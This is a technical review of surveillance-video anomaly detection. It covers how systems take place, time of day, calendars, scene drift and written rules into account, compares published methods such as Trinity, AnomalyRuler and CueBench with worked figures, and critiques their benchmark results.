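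−(x̃ − x) / σ²

Averaged over many examples, this approximates the gradient of ln p(x), which points toward more probable clips. Statisticians call this gradient a "score", but it is a vector and differs from the anomaly score. It tends to be short for ordinary clips and long for improbable ones.

The gradient's length alone can mislead, because it also shrinks to zero at a small local peak of probability, where an unusual clip may lie. Uni-DSM therefore divides the length by a measure of how closely the denoised clip resembles the original, so a poor resemblance raises the anomaly score. The system repeats the calculation at 20 noise levels and combines the scores. Each time, it adds noise to the previous denoised result, so that discrepancies build up.

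The network turns the camera number into a list of 768 values and joins it to a similar list for the noise level. It uses the result to scale and shift the signals in every block, so the same crop can get different scores at different cameras. In one example from NWPU Campus, the score rises for a cyclist on a plaza, although cycling is normal on the roads.

Uni-DSM reached an AUC of 76.9 on NWPU Campus with all frames pooled, and 78.1 when averaged over videos. *Scene-Dependent Prediction in Latent Space for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.6 and 76.9 on the same two measures for an earlier system that also takes the scene into account.

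The scene input makes a fairly small difference in the published tests. On NWPU Campus, removing it lowered the AUC from 70.5 to 69.3 for anticipation, the task of predicting whether an anomaly is about to happen. For detection, the researchers tested the input on ShanghaiTech, where adding it to a basic version of the system raised the pooled AUC from 76.4 to 76.9 and the average over videos from 84.1 to 86.3. Because the rules in ShanghaiTech are the same in every view, the input may have helped there by accounting for differences in lighting and camera angle. These results don't show how much of Uni-DSM's detection score on NWPU Campus comes from context and how much from better denoising.

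*CRCL*, by contrast, treats scene information as a bias to remove. One part of the system learns to recognise the scene from the background, another finds traces of the scene in the features used for detection, and training reduces the influence of those traces. This makes sense for absolute events such as vandalism, where a change of background shouldn't affect the score. For a conditional event such as cycling, it risks removing the information needed to tell the plaza from the road.

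### Why background type is not position

Unlike a camera number, a scene type can carry over to a camera that is new to the system. *Unveiling Context-Related Anomalies* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates people's actions from the scenery and connects the two in a knowledge graph, a network of explicit links that mark combinations as normal or abnormal. In the paper's example, running is normal on a beach and abnormal on a street. New links can extend the graph to cover new combinations. The method's AUC on NWPU Campus was only 0.2 points higher than that of earlier methods.

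The example also shows the risk of general rules about types of scene. Ramachandra and Jones treated jogging on the pavement as normal for their street, so a rule that running is abnormal on streets would have flagged every jogger.

Dividing a scene by appearance alone can miss differences in how things move through it. Two lanes with traffic in opposite directions look alike, so a map of road surfaces can't show that a car is driving on the wrong side. Yang and Radke tested this by replacing their regions with those from a pretrained segmentation network, which labels each pixel by what it depicts. The region score on Street Scene fell from 34.0 to 20.5. Clustering the network's detailed outputs into the same number of regions as their own map raised the score only to 29.1. Their own regions did better because they account for the direction and speed of whatever passes through.

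The same problem arises when people cross only one of two neighbouring lawns. Mumcu and colleagues add the example of parked cars, which may be normal in some spots along a street and not in others. A camera number doesn't solve this either, because it is the same for the whole view. Each Uni-DSM crop includes a little of the surroundings, but if the two lawns look alike, the method has no direct information about which one a person is on.

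Mumcu and colleagues argue that a system for a single view needs both the position and the immediate surroundings. They note that people walk on pavements but not on top of cars. If cars park in a different spot each day, a map of positions would show that people are normal in the parking area, so a person standing on a car roof might also appear normal.

### What each choice costs

Dividing the footage by place makes gaps in it more likely. By the earlier rule of thumb, a camera that a wheelchair user passes about once a week needs three weeks of footage. If a system models 12 regions separately and each wheelchair user appears in only one of them, chosen at random, a wheelchair appears in each region about once in 12 weeks, so each region needs 36 weeks of footage. With 144 squares, each needs 432 weeks, or more than eight years. Real needs are lower, because a person crossing the view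 passes through several regions and wheelchair users mostly keep to certain paths. But the owner should check the amount of footage for each region, since the camera's total can be large even when one region has little or none.

Dividing the camera view into more regions also increases the number of values that must be estimated from the same footage. A Gaussian cluster over six numbers has 6 values for its centre and 21 for its covariance matrix. A region with the maximum of 20 clusters therefore has 559 values, including the cluster weights. Twelve regions have at most 6,708 values, and 144 squares have at most 80,496.

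| Place enters as | Example of a difference it can capture | Data needed | Setup for a new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene type | Beach or street | Examples of each type | Check that the type and its rules fit the site |
| Camera number | Plaza camera or road camera | Normal footage from every camera | Train the shared network again with the new number |
| About a dozen regions | Bike lane or traffic lane | Enough objects in each region | Build a region map and fit a model to each region |
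| Fine grid | Neighbouring patches of one lane | Enough objects in each square | Fit a model to each square and find the empty ones |
| Stored tracks with locations | One parking spot or the next | At least one example of each activity near each spot | Record and store normal tracks |

Mumcu and colleagues acknowledge that training a separate deep network on millions of frames for each camera may be impractical. They suggest reusing pretrained detectors and trackers, so that each site needs only a small model of normal activity. Storing tracks also lets an owner add newly recorded normal activity without retraining a network. Yang and Radke object that storage and search become unmanageable as the footage grows, although discarding near-duplicates slows that growth.

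Any map of positions also depends on the camera staying still. If someone knocks the camera and the picture shifts by 80 pixels, every object in the 144-square grid appears one square away from its correct position, and pedestrians on the pavement may be scored as if they were in the bike lane. The owner then has to realign the map or build a new one. Cameras that pan, tilt and zoom change the picture all the time. Mumcu and colleagues say that one model of a scene could in principle cover such a camera, but all the single-scene research they know of assumes a fixed one. An owner with moving cameras should limit position-based scoring to a few preset views, each with its own map, or ask the supplier for tests on a moving camera.

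## Scoring by time: hour, weekday and event schedule

A map of positions does not distinguish a pavement at noon from the same pavement at 4 a.m. The simplest way to account for time is to divide the day into slots and model normality separately for each, so that the context c in s = −ln p(x | c) is the time slot. Ramachandra and colleagues consider this usually sufficient. They add that time also affects the other types of anomaly, since an object, a movement or a group can be ordinary at one hour and odd at another.

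### Faults of separate time slots

Fixed time slots can cause errors when activity runs past a boundary. Suppose a supermarket closes at 22:00 and the night slot runs from 22:00 to 06:00. Every night a few customers reach their cars at 22:05, so the night model learns to score people walking through the car park as normal, even at 04:00. The owner could start the night slot at 22:30 instead, but if a till breaks down one evening and the last customers leave at 22:35, they may all trigger alarms.

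Shorter slots reduce the blurring but leave less footage for each model. With one slot for each of the week's 168 hours, a month of recording gives each model four or five hours of footage, and the night footage may show almost nobody. An owner can reduce both problems by letting neighbouring slots share footage, giving less weight to events further from the current hour.

A model that scores by hour and weekday treats a public holiday or match day that falls on a Monday like any other Monday. Yang and Radke argue that even a separate model for each hour oversimplifies a baseball stadium, because games start at different times and the whole day's pattern shifts with them.

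In *Lost in Time*, Khor and See (2017) compared each day with the three previous days of the same weekday. The camera overlooked a square in Chrudim, in the Czech Republic, and recorded the same half-hour each day in 2012. Three people marked a day as abnormal if an ad hoc event took place on the square or vehicles drove through it. The system learned the usual paths from the three earlier days, then flagged the day being tested if too many of its paths differed from them. It caught 50 of the 57 abnormal days but also flagged 110 of the 156 normal ones.

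Three days are a small sample of normal activity. Khor and See's second method ignored the weekday and compared the number of moving objects over the half-hour with the numbers from labelled days in the first half of the data. It raised 36 alarms, of which 13 were correct, and missed 10 abnormal days. Khor and See report a precision of 0.67 for this method, but their counts give 0.36.

### Unusual conduct or unusual presence

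A designer who uses time as context must also decide whether the score should measure how unusual a person's behavior is or how unusual it is for such a person to be there at all. These measures can rank the same events in opposite order, as in this example of a public square over a 30-day month.

| | 14:00–15:00 | 03:00–04:00 |
|---|---|---|
| People who cross | 10,000 | 50 |
| People who run | 300 | 5 |
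| Share who run | 3% | 10% |
| Score for running, given presence | 3.51 | 2.30 |
| Runners per hour | 10 | 0.17 |

Among the people present, running is more common at night, so the night runner gets the lower score. But the camera sees ten runners in a typical afternoon hour and only one every six nights, which makes the night runner the rarer event. The two measures are linked:

runners per hour = people per hour × p(run | present, hour)

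This is 333 × 0.03 = 10 in the afternoon and 1.67 × 0.10 = 0.17 at night. The score −ln p(x | c) has so far used only the second factor in each product, which doesn't depend on how empty the square is.

Scoring presence works better for a school yard that closes at night, because anyone there at 03:00 deserves a look, whether they run or walk. On a public square it would burden everyone who is out late, because the camera records only 1.5 walkers per hour at night, which makes even a person walking home rarer than an afternoon runner. A system can calculate both numbers and show the operator which one triggered the alarm.

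Five runners out of 50 people are also weak evidence. The true share could plausibly be from about 3 to 22 per cent, which puts the score between 1.5 and 3.4. At 3 per cent, runners would make up hardly more of the people present at night than in the afternoon. Even that range assumes that the five cases are independent. If one baker jogs to work past the camera five times a month, the count reflects the baker's routine rather than how common running is at night.

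### How Trinity compares a clip with the calendar

Trinity, a system Yang and Radke published in 2024, uses one model for all hours and takes the time as an input. This input includes the hour, the weekday, the starting hour of any game that day, and whether the clip falls between two hours before and three hours after the game starts. Trinity encodes this information as 56 zeros and ones. A small network converts them into a description of the context and uses it to adjust what the system treats as normal in each part of the picture.

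Two other branches describe the video. The motion branch divides the picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches and records how much moves in each of 12 directions and how fast. It then replaces each patch's record with the closest of 512 learned motion patterns. This could hide a new kind of movement, so the branch also encodes the difference between the record and the pattern, which is large when nothing similar occurred in training. The appearance branch uses features from a network trained to predict the next frame. Neither branch needs to detect or follow individuals, who often block one another from view in a crowd.

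Each branch produces a list of 512 numbers for the whole clip, and the lists share one mathematical space so that the system can measure how well they match. Trinity trains on 12 clips at a time, increasing the match between each video and its own time description and reducing its match with the other 11 descriptions. A drawback is that training also pushes apart clips from nearly identical situations, such as two quiet Tuesday mornings. Yang and Radke plan to look for a better way of choosing the mismatched pairs.

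For a new clip, Trinity calculates the match

m = ½ [σ(c·v / τ) + σ(c·a / τ)]

where c, v and a are the lists for context, motion and appearance. The products c·v and c·a are large when the lists agree, τ is a scale that the system learns, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. On the stadium footage, the anomaly score is

1 − (0.3q + 0.7m)

where q measures how well the system predicted the next frame. A poor match with the calendar therefore raises the score even if every movement in the clip is familiar.

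Trinity avoids separate models, but its time code changes completely between 14:59 and 15:00 and doesn't represent 14:00 as closer to 15:00 than to 03:00. The network has to learn from footage which hours resemble each other.

### Tests at the stadium

Yang and Radke collected 2,000 videos of about one minute each from a public webcam at Wrigley Field, a baseball stadium in Chicago, over three months. A separate model for every hour of the week would have had about 12 videos, even without separating game days from other days.

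Real anomalies were scarce, so the researchers made artificial ones by giving normal videos false time labels. They scored 20 normal videos twice, first with the true labels and then with false ones. For example, they relabeled a video of people leaving after a night game as coming from a day without a game. An ideal system would find every frame normal the first time and abnormal the second.

Trinity reached a frame-level AUC of 92.0 in this test. Three older methods scored 50.0, as any method that doesn't receive the label must, because it gives the same video the same scores both times. Comparing Trinity's own branches is more useful. Motion and context alone reached 87.9, and appearance and context alone reached 76.5. A crowd entering the stadium looks much like a crowd leaving it in a still picture. In another video, the only clue was sandwich boards standing on the pavement too early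 for the new game time, which the motion branch couldn't detect.

The test shows that Trinity uses the calendar, but it is easier than real surveillance because a false label conflicts with the whole scene, whereas a real intruder may fill a tiny part of the picture. Yang and Radke also compared versions of the system on the same kind of relabelled videos, with results from 85.8 to 92.0, so the best figure may somewhat overstate the system's performance.

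On 64 real anomalous events in 12 videos, Trinity scored 75.5, compared with 69.4 to 72.3 for the older methods. The lead is small partly because many of these events would be abnormal at any hour, so methods without the calendar can detect them too. Others depended on context, such as people running in the middle of the night, an ambulance driving against the normal flow of traffic and unexpected groups outside the stadium.

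The researchers also tested an invented holiday on UCSD Ped2, the walkway dataset in which bicycles are abnormal. They moved three test videos with cyclists into the training footage under the label "Biker Day", which made cycling normal on that day only. Trinity gave one remaining video, which shows a cyclist throughout, a high anomaly score without the label and a low score with it. Its overall AUC rose from 97.9 on the original dataset to 98.5, though the new test set lacked the three moved videos. The AUC of the frame-prediction network without the calendar fell from 94.3 to 92.4.

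Such a system depends on a correct calendar. If rain delays a game by three hours and nobody updates the schedule, the system scores the crowd under the wrong label, as in the swapped-label test, and will raise alarms about thousands of ordinary spectators even though it is working correctly.

### Alarms for absence

An empty scene can be an anomaly, as when nobody is at a school gate on a school morning. A system that scores each detected person or vehicle has nothing to score in such a scene, but Trinity can score it because it compares the whole clip with the calendar. In one case, Yang and Radke relabelled a video from 13:00 on a Monday without a game to say that a game would start at 14:00, which made the missing crowd the anomaly.

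Simple counts can also reveal activity that is unusual for the time. *Statistical Models for Event Detection in Count Data*, a web page from the University of California, Irvine, describes a 2006 model that learned how the number of people passing through the doors of a campus building normally varies over time. It treats a sustained rise or, more rarely, a fall in the count as an event. Because the model assumes that events last, it can detect a slight change that continues for some time.

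The basic calculation uses the same formula as the earlier estimate of how long to record. If a camera sees λ people on average in ten minutes and they arrive independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), and the anomaly score is

s = −ln e^(−λ) = λ

The score for an empty scene therefore equals the average number of people the camera records per interval at that time. An empty school gate scores 40 in the ten minutes before lessons, when 40 people usually pass, and 0.5 at night, when the average is 0.5. With a threshold of 6, an empty scene can trigger an alarm only at times when the camera normally records more than six people per interval.

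People arrive in groups, for instance when a bus stops, so an empty interval is usually less surprising than this formula implies. An operator also can't tell from an absence alarm alone whether the school is closed for a holiday missing from the calendar, a delivery van is blocking the view, or the detector has failed.

### Time in work from 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) lists changes between time periods among the reasons models perform worse on new footage. But a paper that mentions time may not test the effect of the time of day or the calendar. Yang and Radke's later system, which uses 12 regions on Street Scene, accounts only for place.

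*Context-Aware Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Using Contrastive and Predictive Spatiotemporal Modeling* (Khan, Hasan and Justice, 2025) describes a system with a text input for the time, the day or a description of the scene. In the experiments, however, the context module received a frame from the middle of each clip. On UCF-Crime, a collection of YouTube videos from many unrelated places, adding this module raised the AUC from 70.4 to 84.5, which is evidence for using visual context but not for using time.

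Suppliers may also use "temporal context" to mean the order of events within a clip. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "time" in this sense for one of its branches. A buyer can check whether a system uses clock time by asking for a swapped-label test on footage from the site, which needs only normal recordings and a few false time labels. If the scores don't change when the label does, the system isn't using clock time.

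### When the scene changes

Even a system with the right calendar goes out of date through drift, a lasting change in the scene or in people's habits. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the seasons with a thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. Their LTD dataset contains 298 hours of footage from January to August, in two-minute clips taken every half hour. They trained six models on footage from February and tested them on three other months.

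The table shows five of the six models. The first three rebuild or predict images, and a higher error is worse. MNAD is an anomaly detector that stores typical patterns in a memory. The last two detect people, and a higher score is better.

| Model and measure | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder, error | 0.0042 | 0.0109 | 0.0147 |
| MNAD, rebuilding the frame, error | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
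| MNAD, predicting the next frame, error | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| YOLOv5, detection score | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| Faster R-CNN, detection score | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |

The autoencoder's error was three and a half times as high in August as in January. If an owner had set the alarm threshold in winter, that rise could have made ordinary summer scenes trigger alarms. Nikolov and colleagues did not test this, because they compared errors rather than counting correct and false alarms. The version that predicts the next frame had a steady error, but for the same reason, this doesn't prove that it would still find anomalies. The researchers think this version can copy the background through shortcuts in the network, and it might copy an unusual object just as well.

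The fall in detection scores matters for any system that detects people before scoring them, because it can't score people it misses. The tests of the two detectors used only 100 images per month, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Temperature and humidity were most strongly linked to performance, followed by the change between day and night and the amount of activity. Part of this is specific to thermal cameras, because people can appear lighter than the background in one season and darker in another. Ordinary cameras are affected by other changes, such as longer shadows and earlier darkness, so the Aalborg figures can't predict their errors. A successor, *LTDv2* (2025), covers nine months and adds weather data to each clip, but it also uses a thermal camera.

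Training on footage from a longer period reduced the problem. The simple autoencoder's August error was 0.0242 after training on one February day, but 0.0147 after training on the same number of images from the whole month. Nikolov and colleagues also built a drift detector, which flags days when the autoencoder's error is unusual given the weather and the time of day. It found the first long run of such days on 5 March. They then added a week of footage from that point and retrained the models. The August error of MNAD's rebuilding version fell from 0.0048 to 0.0025, and YOLOv5's August score rose from 0.483 to 0.611. The retraining also used twice as many images, which may account for part of the gain.

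### Updating without learning the wrong thing

Hashimoto, Konishi and colleagues (2025) warn in *CADE* that retraining a network on new footage alone can make it worse at handling old footage. A network trained only on summer footage would have to relearn winter every year. Doshi and Yilmaz (2022), in *Rethinking Video Anomaly Detection*, avoid this by mixing stored examples with new ones at each update. Their system describes a scene by the objects in it, how predictably they move, whether it is a weekday or weekend, and whether it is the active or inactive part of the day or night. It raises the anomaly score when this description is far from those of earlier normal examples.

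The system was tested on NOLA, a week of footage from a street camera in New Orleans. In this dataset, loitering counts as normal by day and abnormal at night. The first batch of training footage came mainly from weekdays, and the busier weekend caused several false alarms. These became less frequent as the system received ten more batches. A combined score for alarm precision and speed, where 1 is best, rose from 0.235 after the first update to 0.401 after the tenth. Two older methods, whose scores fell at several updates, ended at 0.271 and 0.280.

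The comparison favoured the new system because the older methods weren't given the day and time. Doshi and Yilmaz explain in their supplement that they found no straightforward way to do this. Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2022) also object in *CHAD* that NOLA's labels and documentation don't make clear what counts as an anomaly, and that this makes fair comparisons impossible. A week of footage can show that a system adapts to the recurring change of a weekend, but not that it copes with a new season or a rebuilt street.

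The updates in NOLA carry no labels. Doshi and Yilmaz assume that the new footage is normal and say that a robust system may tolerate some anomalies in it. On a real street, this assumption can turn repeated misconduct into normal behaviour. Suppose that mopeds make up 1 in 10,000 crossings of a pedestrian square, which gives them a score of 9.2. Then riders discover a short cut, and mopeds rise to 1 in 100. If the system updates its estimate every day, giving 5 per cent of the weight to the latest day, the estimated share after t days is

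p(t) = 0.01 − 0.0099 × 0.95^t

With a threshold of 6, the alarms stop after six updates. If the latest day gets only 1 per cent of the weight, they stop after 28 updates, but the system also takes longer to stop flagging harmless changes.

Construction work can cause the same problem by making some conduct temporarily acceptable. If a building site closes the pavement for three months, pedestrians have to walk in the road, and the system's owner will want it to accept this. The system may still treat people in the road as normal after the pavement reopens. The owner can prevent this by storing the construction footage under its own label, as Yang and Radke did with Biker Day, and switching the label off when the work ends.

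The owner can keep a written rule that updates don't change for conduct that should always raise an alarm. The owner can also hold back footage that triggered an alarm until an operator approves it for training, although a busy site may produce more than anyone can review. The owner should also keep a fixed set of test clips, including a moped on the square, and replay them after every update. If the moped no longer triggers an alarm, the owner can restore the previous version of the model.

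## Using vision-language models and written rules

A learned model of normality needs days or weeks of footage before it can score anything, whereas a vision-language model can score a clip as soon as the camera is connected. It can do this because its training on pictures and text from elsewhere covers fights, fires and bank lobbies in general. That training doesn't cover the particular lobby on camera or the monthly drill in which staff run through it, so designers and operators try to supply such local facts as text.

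### From frames to a score

Long videos exceed the input limit of these models, so most systems split them into segments. *LATERN* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The system gives the model some frames from each segment, along with an instruction, and the model returns a short explanation and a 1 (abnormal) or a 0 (normal). The system then smooths these answers into a continuous anomaly score. If five segments in a row get 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, a three-segment average gives each of the middle three 0.67, so one wrong "normal" during a long fight doesn't interrupt the alarm. The same averaging lowers the score of an event that fills only one segment to 0.33.

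In *MoG-VLM* (2026), a vision-language model writes a caption for a frame, and a language model reads the caption and returns a score from 0 to 1. Anything the caption leaves out can't affect the score. The instruction covers violence, accidents and suspicious behaviour, plus anything that departs from "typical video footage", which is a different standard from what is typical at the site.

Running a large model on every frame takes a lot of computation. *Cerberus* (2025) uses CLIP, a much smaller model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to discard irrelevant frames before the large model examines the rest. *MoG-VLM* samples more frames where there is movement and looks most closely around frames that already have a high score. This reduces computation, but the system may examine fewer frames of a person who has collapsed and lies still than of someone running for a bus.

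The usual procedure scores each segment separately, so the model can't compare a segment with what came before. Piehl and Ye add a memory of earlier segments. Their system picks earlier frames that differ from one another and has the model summarise them in two to four bullet points, without judging whether anything is abnormal. It adds the summary to the next instruction only if the summary matches the current frames closely enough. This check keeps out misleading summaries, but it could also exclude the history when the scene changes sharply, because frames of a sudden fight may not match a summary of the calm before it. The memory also covers only the current video, so it can show that a corridor has filled up in the last few minutes but not that this happens every Tuesday.

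### Separate branches for surroundings, objects and sequence

A model can also describe the surroundings before it judges the event. CSI-VAD, the system in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, does this in one of three branches that examine the same video separately.

The environment branch uses the first, middle and last frames to describe the place, the time of day and what usually happens in such a place. The model then uses this description to judge a larger sample of frames. The object branch detects and tracks people and things at ten frames a second and draws a coloured box around each, so that the model can follow them from frame to frame. The time branch writes captions for sampled frames, divides them into stages where their content changes, and summarises each stage. A language model judges the sequence of summaries without seeing the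 frames. The time branch does not take the time of day into account; only the environment branch does, and it has to infer the time from the frames.

Each branch returns a label, an explanation and a score between 0 and 1. The system can combine the scores by taking the highest, the average, or

s = 1 − (1 − sₑ)(1 − sₒ)(1 − sₜ)

where sₑ, sₒ and sₜ are the scores for environment, objects and time. This formula, called noisy-OR, lets weak signs add up. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.37, but noisy-OR gives 0.78. It works best when the branches make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful here because they share the same footage and two of them use the same model.

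With 32 frames per video, noisy-OR reached an AUC of 89.1 on UCF-Crime, compared with 81.5 when the same model judged the whole video in one step. On UBnormal, a set of computer-generated scenes, noisy-OR reached 72.2, compared with 59.2 for the one-step method. These figures measure how well the system ranks whole videos, so they aren't comparable with frame-level AUC. With 256 frames, noisy-OR's lead on UCF-Crime shrank from 7.6 points to 4.5, because the one-step method improved more.

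It is unclear how much of the gain comes from context. In yes-or-no decisions on UCF-Crime, the environment branch alone found 51 per cent of the abnormal videos, the same as the one-step method. When a video was counted as abnormal if any branch flagged it, the share found was 69 per cent. Three attempts will often find more abnormal videos than one attempt, whatever they examine, and the published comparison has no control in which the model answers the plain question three times. The surroundings did help in one example, where a car park at night suddenly became brighter. The one-step method gave a false alarm, but the environment branch recognised an ordinary car park with moving cars.

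In another example, all three branches missed a brief event because none of the sampled frames showed it. In a ten-minute video, 32 evenly spaced frames are about 19 seconds apart, so a five-second event has a 27 per cent chance of appearing in one. With 256 frames, the gap is 2.3 seconds and at least one frame will show the event, but the model has eight times as many frames to process. It would therefore help owners to ask how many seconds separate the frames, since 32 frames are much closer together in a ten-second clip than in a ten-minute one.

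### Rules drawn from normal footage

A model that relies on general knowledge can miss behaviour that is abnormal at a particular site. In *Follow the Rules*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model classify ShanghaiTech frames as normal or abnormal from text descriptions. It labelled almost every frame normal and caught only 6.2 per cent of the abnormal ones. GPT-4V, then a leading model, typically classified skateboarding as normal, although a campus may forbid it.

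Their system, AnomalyRuler, was an early attempt to correct this with rules based on the site's own footage. A vision-language model describes the people and objects in ten random frames of normal activity. From each description, a language model writes rules for what is normal, then derives the opposite rules for what is abnormal. If people walk, for example, "non-walking movement" such as cycling becomes abnormal. The language model then merges the ten sets of rules, keeping the normal activities that recur, so that one misread frame has less effect on the rules. To judge new footage, the system describes each frame, smooths out isolated errors and has another language model check the description against the rules.

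With the rules, the share of abnormal frames found rose to 64.3 per cent, and 90.2 per cent of the flagged frames were abnormal. The owner can also read and correct the rules, which is impossible with a neural network's weights.

The published list for ShanghaiTech shows why someone should read it. It counts standing near a trash bin as normal and loitering around one as abnormal, but gives no time limit to separate the two. It also flags running, lingering near a sensitive area "without a clear purpose", and yellow objects when they are uncommon. Ten frames of people walking can't establish that running is rare, so much of the abnormal half of the list must come from the language model's general knowledge. The instruction also named the ShanghaiTech dataset, so the model may have known from published papers which events count as abnormal there, but it would have no such papers to draw on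 for a private car park.

Adding footage can make the rules worse. In one test, increasing the number of reference frames to more than 100 lowered the AUC from 85.9 to 72.2, which Yang and colleagues attribute to redundant information in a long instruction. Leaving out the abnormal rules lowered the score by almost 19 points, because the model then flagged harmless variations such as walking with an umbrella.

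Yang and colleagues also applied the ShanghaiTech rules to the UCSD Ped2 walkway. The basic version of their system scored 97.4 with these rules and 96.5 with rules from Ped2's own footage. They present this as evidence that written rules adapt well to new places. But both datasets show campuses where walking is normal and cycling is not, so the result doesn't show that rules would transfer to a street with a bike lane.

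*AgenticVAU* (2026) needs no reference footage. Its system describes the surroundings and common activities in the video being examined, then turns that description and the user's question into visual rules for the scene. The drawback is that the rules are based on the same video they are used to judge. If a car park recording shows little except someone trying door handles, the system may treat that as a common activity.

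### Rules typed by the operator

An operator can also type the event to look for. *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to find the frame in a short segment that best matches the typed words. It then gives a vision-language model three pictures: that frame, a copy that emphasises the matching areas, and a grid of four moments that shows movement. The model rates how clearly the event is present in each picture, from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of the three ratings gives the anomaly score.

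The model only detects whether the event is visible, and the operator supplies the context by choosing different words for each camera. Ahn and colleagues give the example of typing "car" for a campus and "person" for a road. On ShanghaiTech, the AUC was 98.1 for fighting and 81.3 for loitering, but only 60.1 for running, which is not far above chance. On Avenue, the AUC for running was 77.9.

These averages may be somewhat optimistic. For nine of the eleven event types on ShanghaiTech, the full system's score equals the better score of two simpler versions, one without the emphasised copy and one without the grid. This suggests that the researchers chose the weights separately for each event. An operator who types a new event has no labelled examples to use for choosing them.

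Longer instructions can restrict what the model takes into account. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) gives the model a list of event definitions, forbids it to infer intent, identity or emotions, and lets it answer "UNKNOWN" when footage is unclear, which is safer than forcing a yes or no. The instructions also forbid it to use metadata, so a rule that depends on the hour would need another way to get the time.

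Rules can name the setting. *Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning* (2026) uses rules of the form "when in this scene, if this happens, judge it as that". Its published examples for shooting cover a street, a room, a battlefield and a robbery, but shooting counts as abnormal in all of them. To handle events that are abnormal only in some settings, the list would also need rules that classify the same event as normal, such as one for gunfire at a shooting range.

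Typing a rule doesn't guarantee that the system follows it. Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, call a system definition-blind if its scores stay the same when the user asks for a different event. A definition-blind system that receives the word "explosion" will flag shootings too. The usual tests can hide this fault because they mostly compare the requested event with normal frames. The overall AUC is a weighted average,

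AUC = w × AUC(normal) + (1 − w) × AUC(other)

where AUC(normal) measures how well the system ranks the requested event above normal frames, AUC(other) how well it ranks that event above other anomalies, and w is the share of normal frames among those that should score low. In one common test on UCF-Crime, w is 0.964. LaGoVAD, a system built to accept typed definitions, scored 80.8 against normal frames and 49.9 against other anomalies, which is chance. Its overall score was still 79.7.

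Song and Lee's own method, DeCoS, compares each frame with several definitions at once and subtracts the average match, so a frame gains nothing from looking abnormal under every definition. This raised the score against other anomalies to 64.6 on UCF-Crime and 88.1 on XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes. An owner can run a simple version of the test by typing "fighting" and then "cycling" and scoring the same clips with each. If the scores barely differ, the typed words have little effect.

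Their test used named events, whereas a site rule usually adds conditions, as in "running in the lobby after 22:00". Only the running has to be judged from the video, since the camera system already has the time and location. It is more reliable to have the model answer only whether someone is running and let ordinary software check the clock and the camera number. When an alarm is wrong, the operator can then see which condition was misjudged.

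### How well models judge conditional events

*CueBench* tests whether models can use visible context. It labels 174 kinds of scene and 198 attributes as well as the events, and the attributes often determine whether an event is abnormal. For example, riding a motorcycle becomes abnormal when the rider has no helmet, and drinking in a bar becomes abnormal when the drinker is drunk.

Yu and colleagues tested ten existing models and Cue-R1, a small model they had trained on other videos from the collection. The table gives results for five of the eleven, on a scale of 0 to 100.

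| Model | Name the scene | Name the attribute | Name the event | Judge the event in context | Find the abnormal moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.9 | 19.6 | 38.4 | 3.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.7 | 38.3 | 35.5 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 37.7 | 19.7 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Cue-R1 | 82.3 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 13.6 | 35.2 |

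The first three columns measure how close the model's wording is to the correct label. For the fourth, the model must identify the event, scene and attribute together and rate how abnormal the combination is. The test then places the answer in a tree of events and gives credit if it is near the correct branch. The last column measures the overlap between the stretches of video the model marked and the truly abnormal ones.

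The published formula for the fourth column divides the credit by the number of answers multiplied by the number of correct labels, so a perfect answer for a video with two labelled events scores only 50. The very low numbers in that column therefore don't mean that the models were wrong 97 per cent of the time, and they are more useful for comparing models than as percentages. Even so, the models recognised scenes much better than they judged events in context. Cue-R1's lead shows that training helps, though some of that lead probably comes from learning the benchmark's categories and answer format.

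All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and no *CueBench* results appear to have been published for models from 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *TAU-Bench*, a different test published in August 2026, still found that models were good at some aspects of understanding an anomaly and weak at others. Neither test covers unwritten local habits, such as people normally avoiding one of two similar lawns, which can't be seen in a clip the way a helmet or a green light can.

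### The dispute over general models

Mumcu and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much effort into models meant to work in every scene. The table shows their full Street Scene comparison, including VERA, a fourth general system.

| System | What it learned from the street | AUC on UCF-Crime | AUC on Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | Nothing | 0.82 | 0.53 |
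| LAVAD | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Videos labelled as abnormal | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Yang and Radke's region model | Normal activity in each region | Not tested | 0.67 |
| T-EVAL with text descriptions | Normal tracks and descriptions | Not tested | 0.67 |

VERA's AUC of 0.00 on Street Scene is misleading. VERA labels each frame normal or abnormal, and it labeled every Street Scene frame normal. AUC is the chance that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal one, with ties usually counted as half. Because every frame got the same score, the usual calculation gives an AUC of 0.5. Mumcu and colleagues instead reasoned that VERA detects nothing until the false alarm rate reaches 1, which leaves no area under the curve. With an AUC of 0.5, VERA's drop from UCF-Crime is 0.36, the same as VADTree's, rather than 0.86. VERA is still useless on Street Scene because it never raised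 an alarm, even though its training had included all the abnormal videos in the test.

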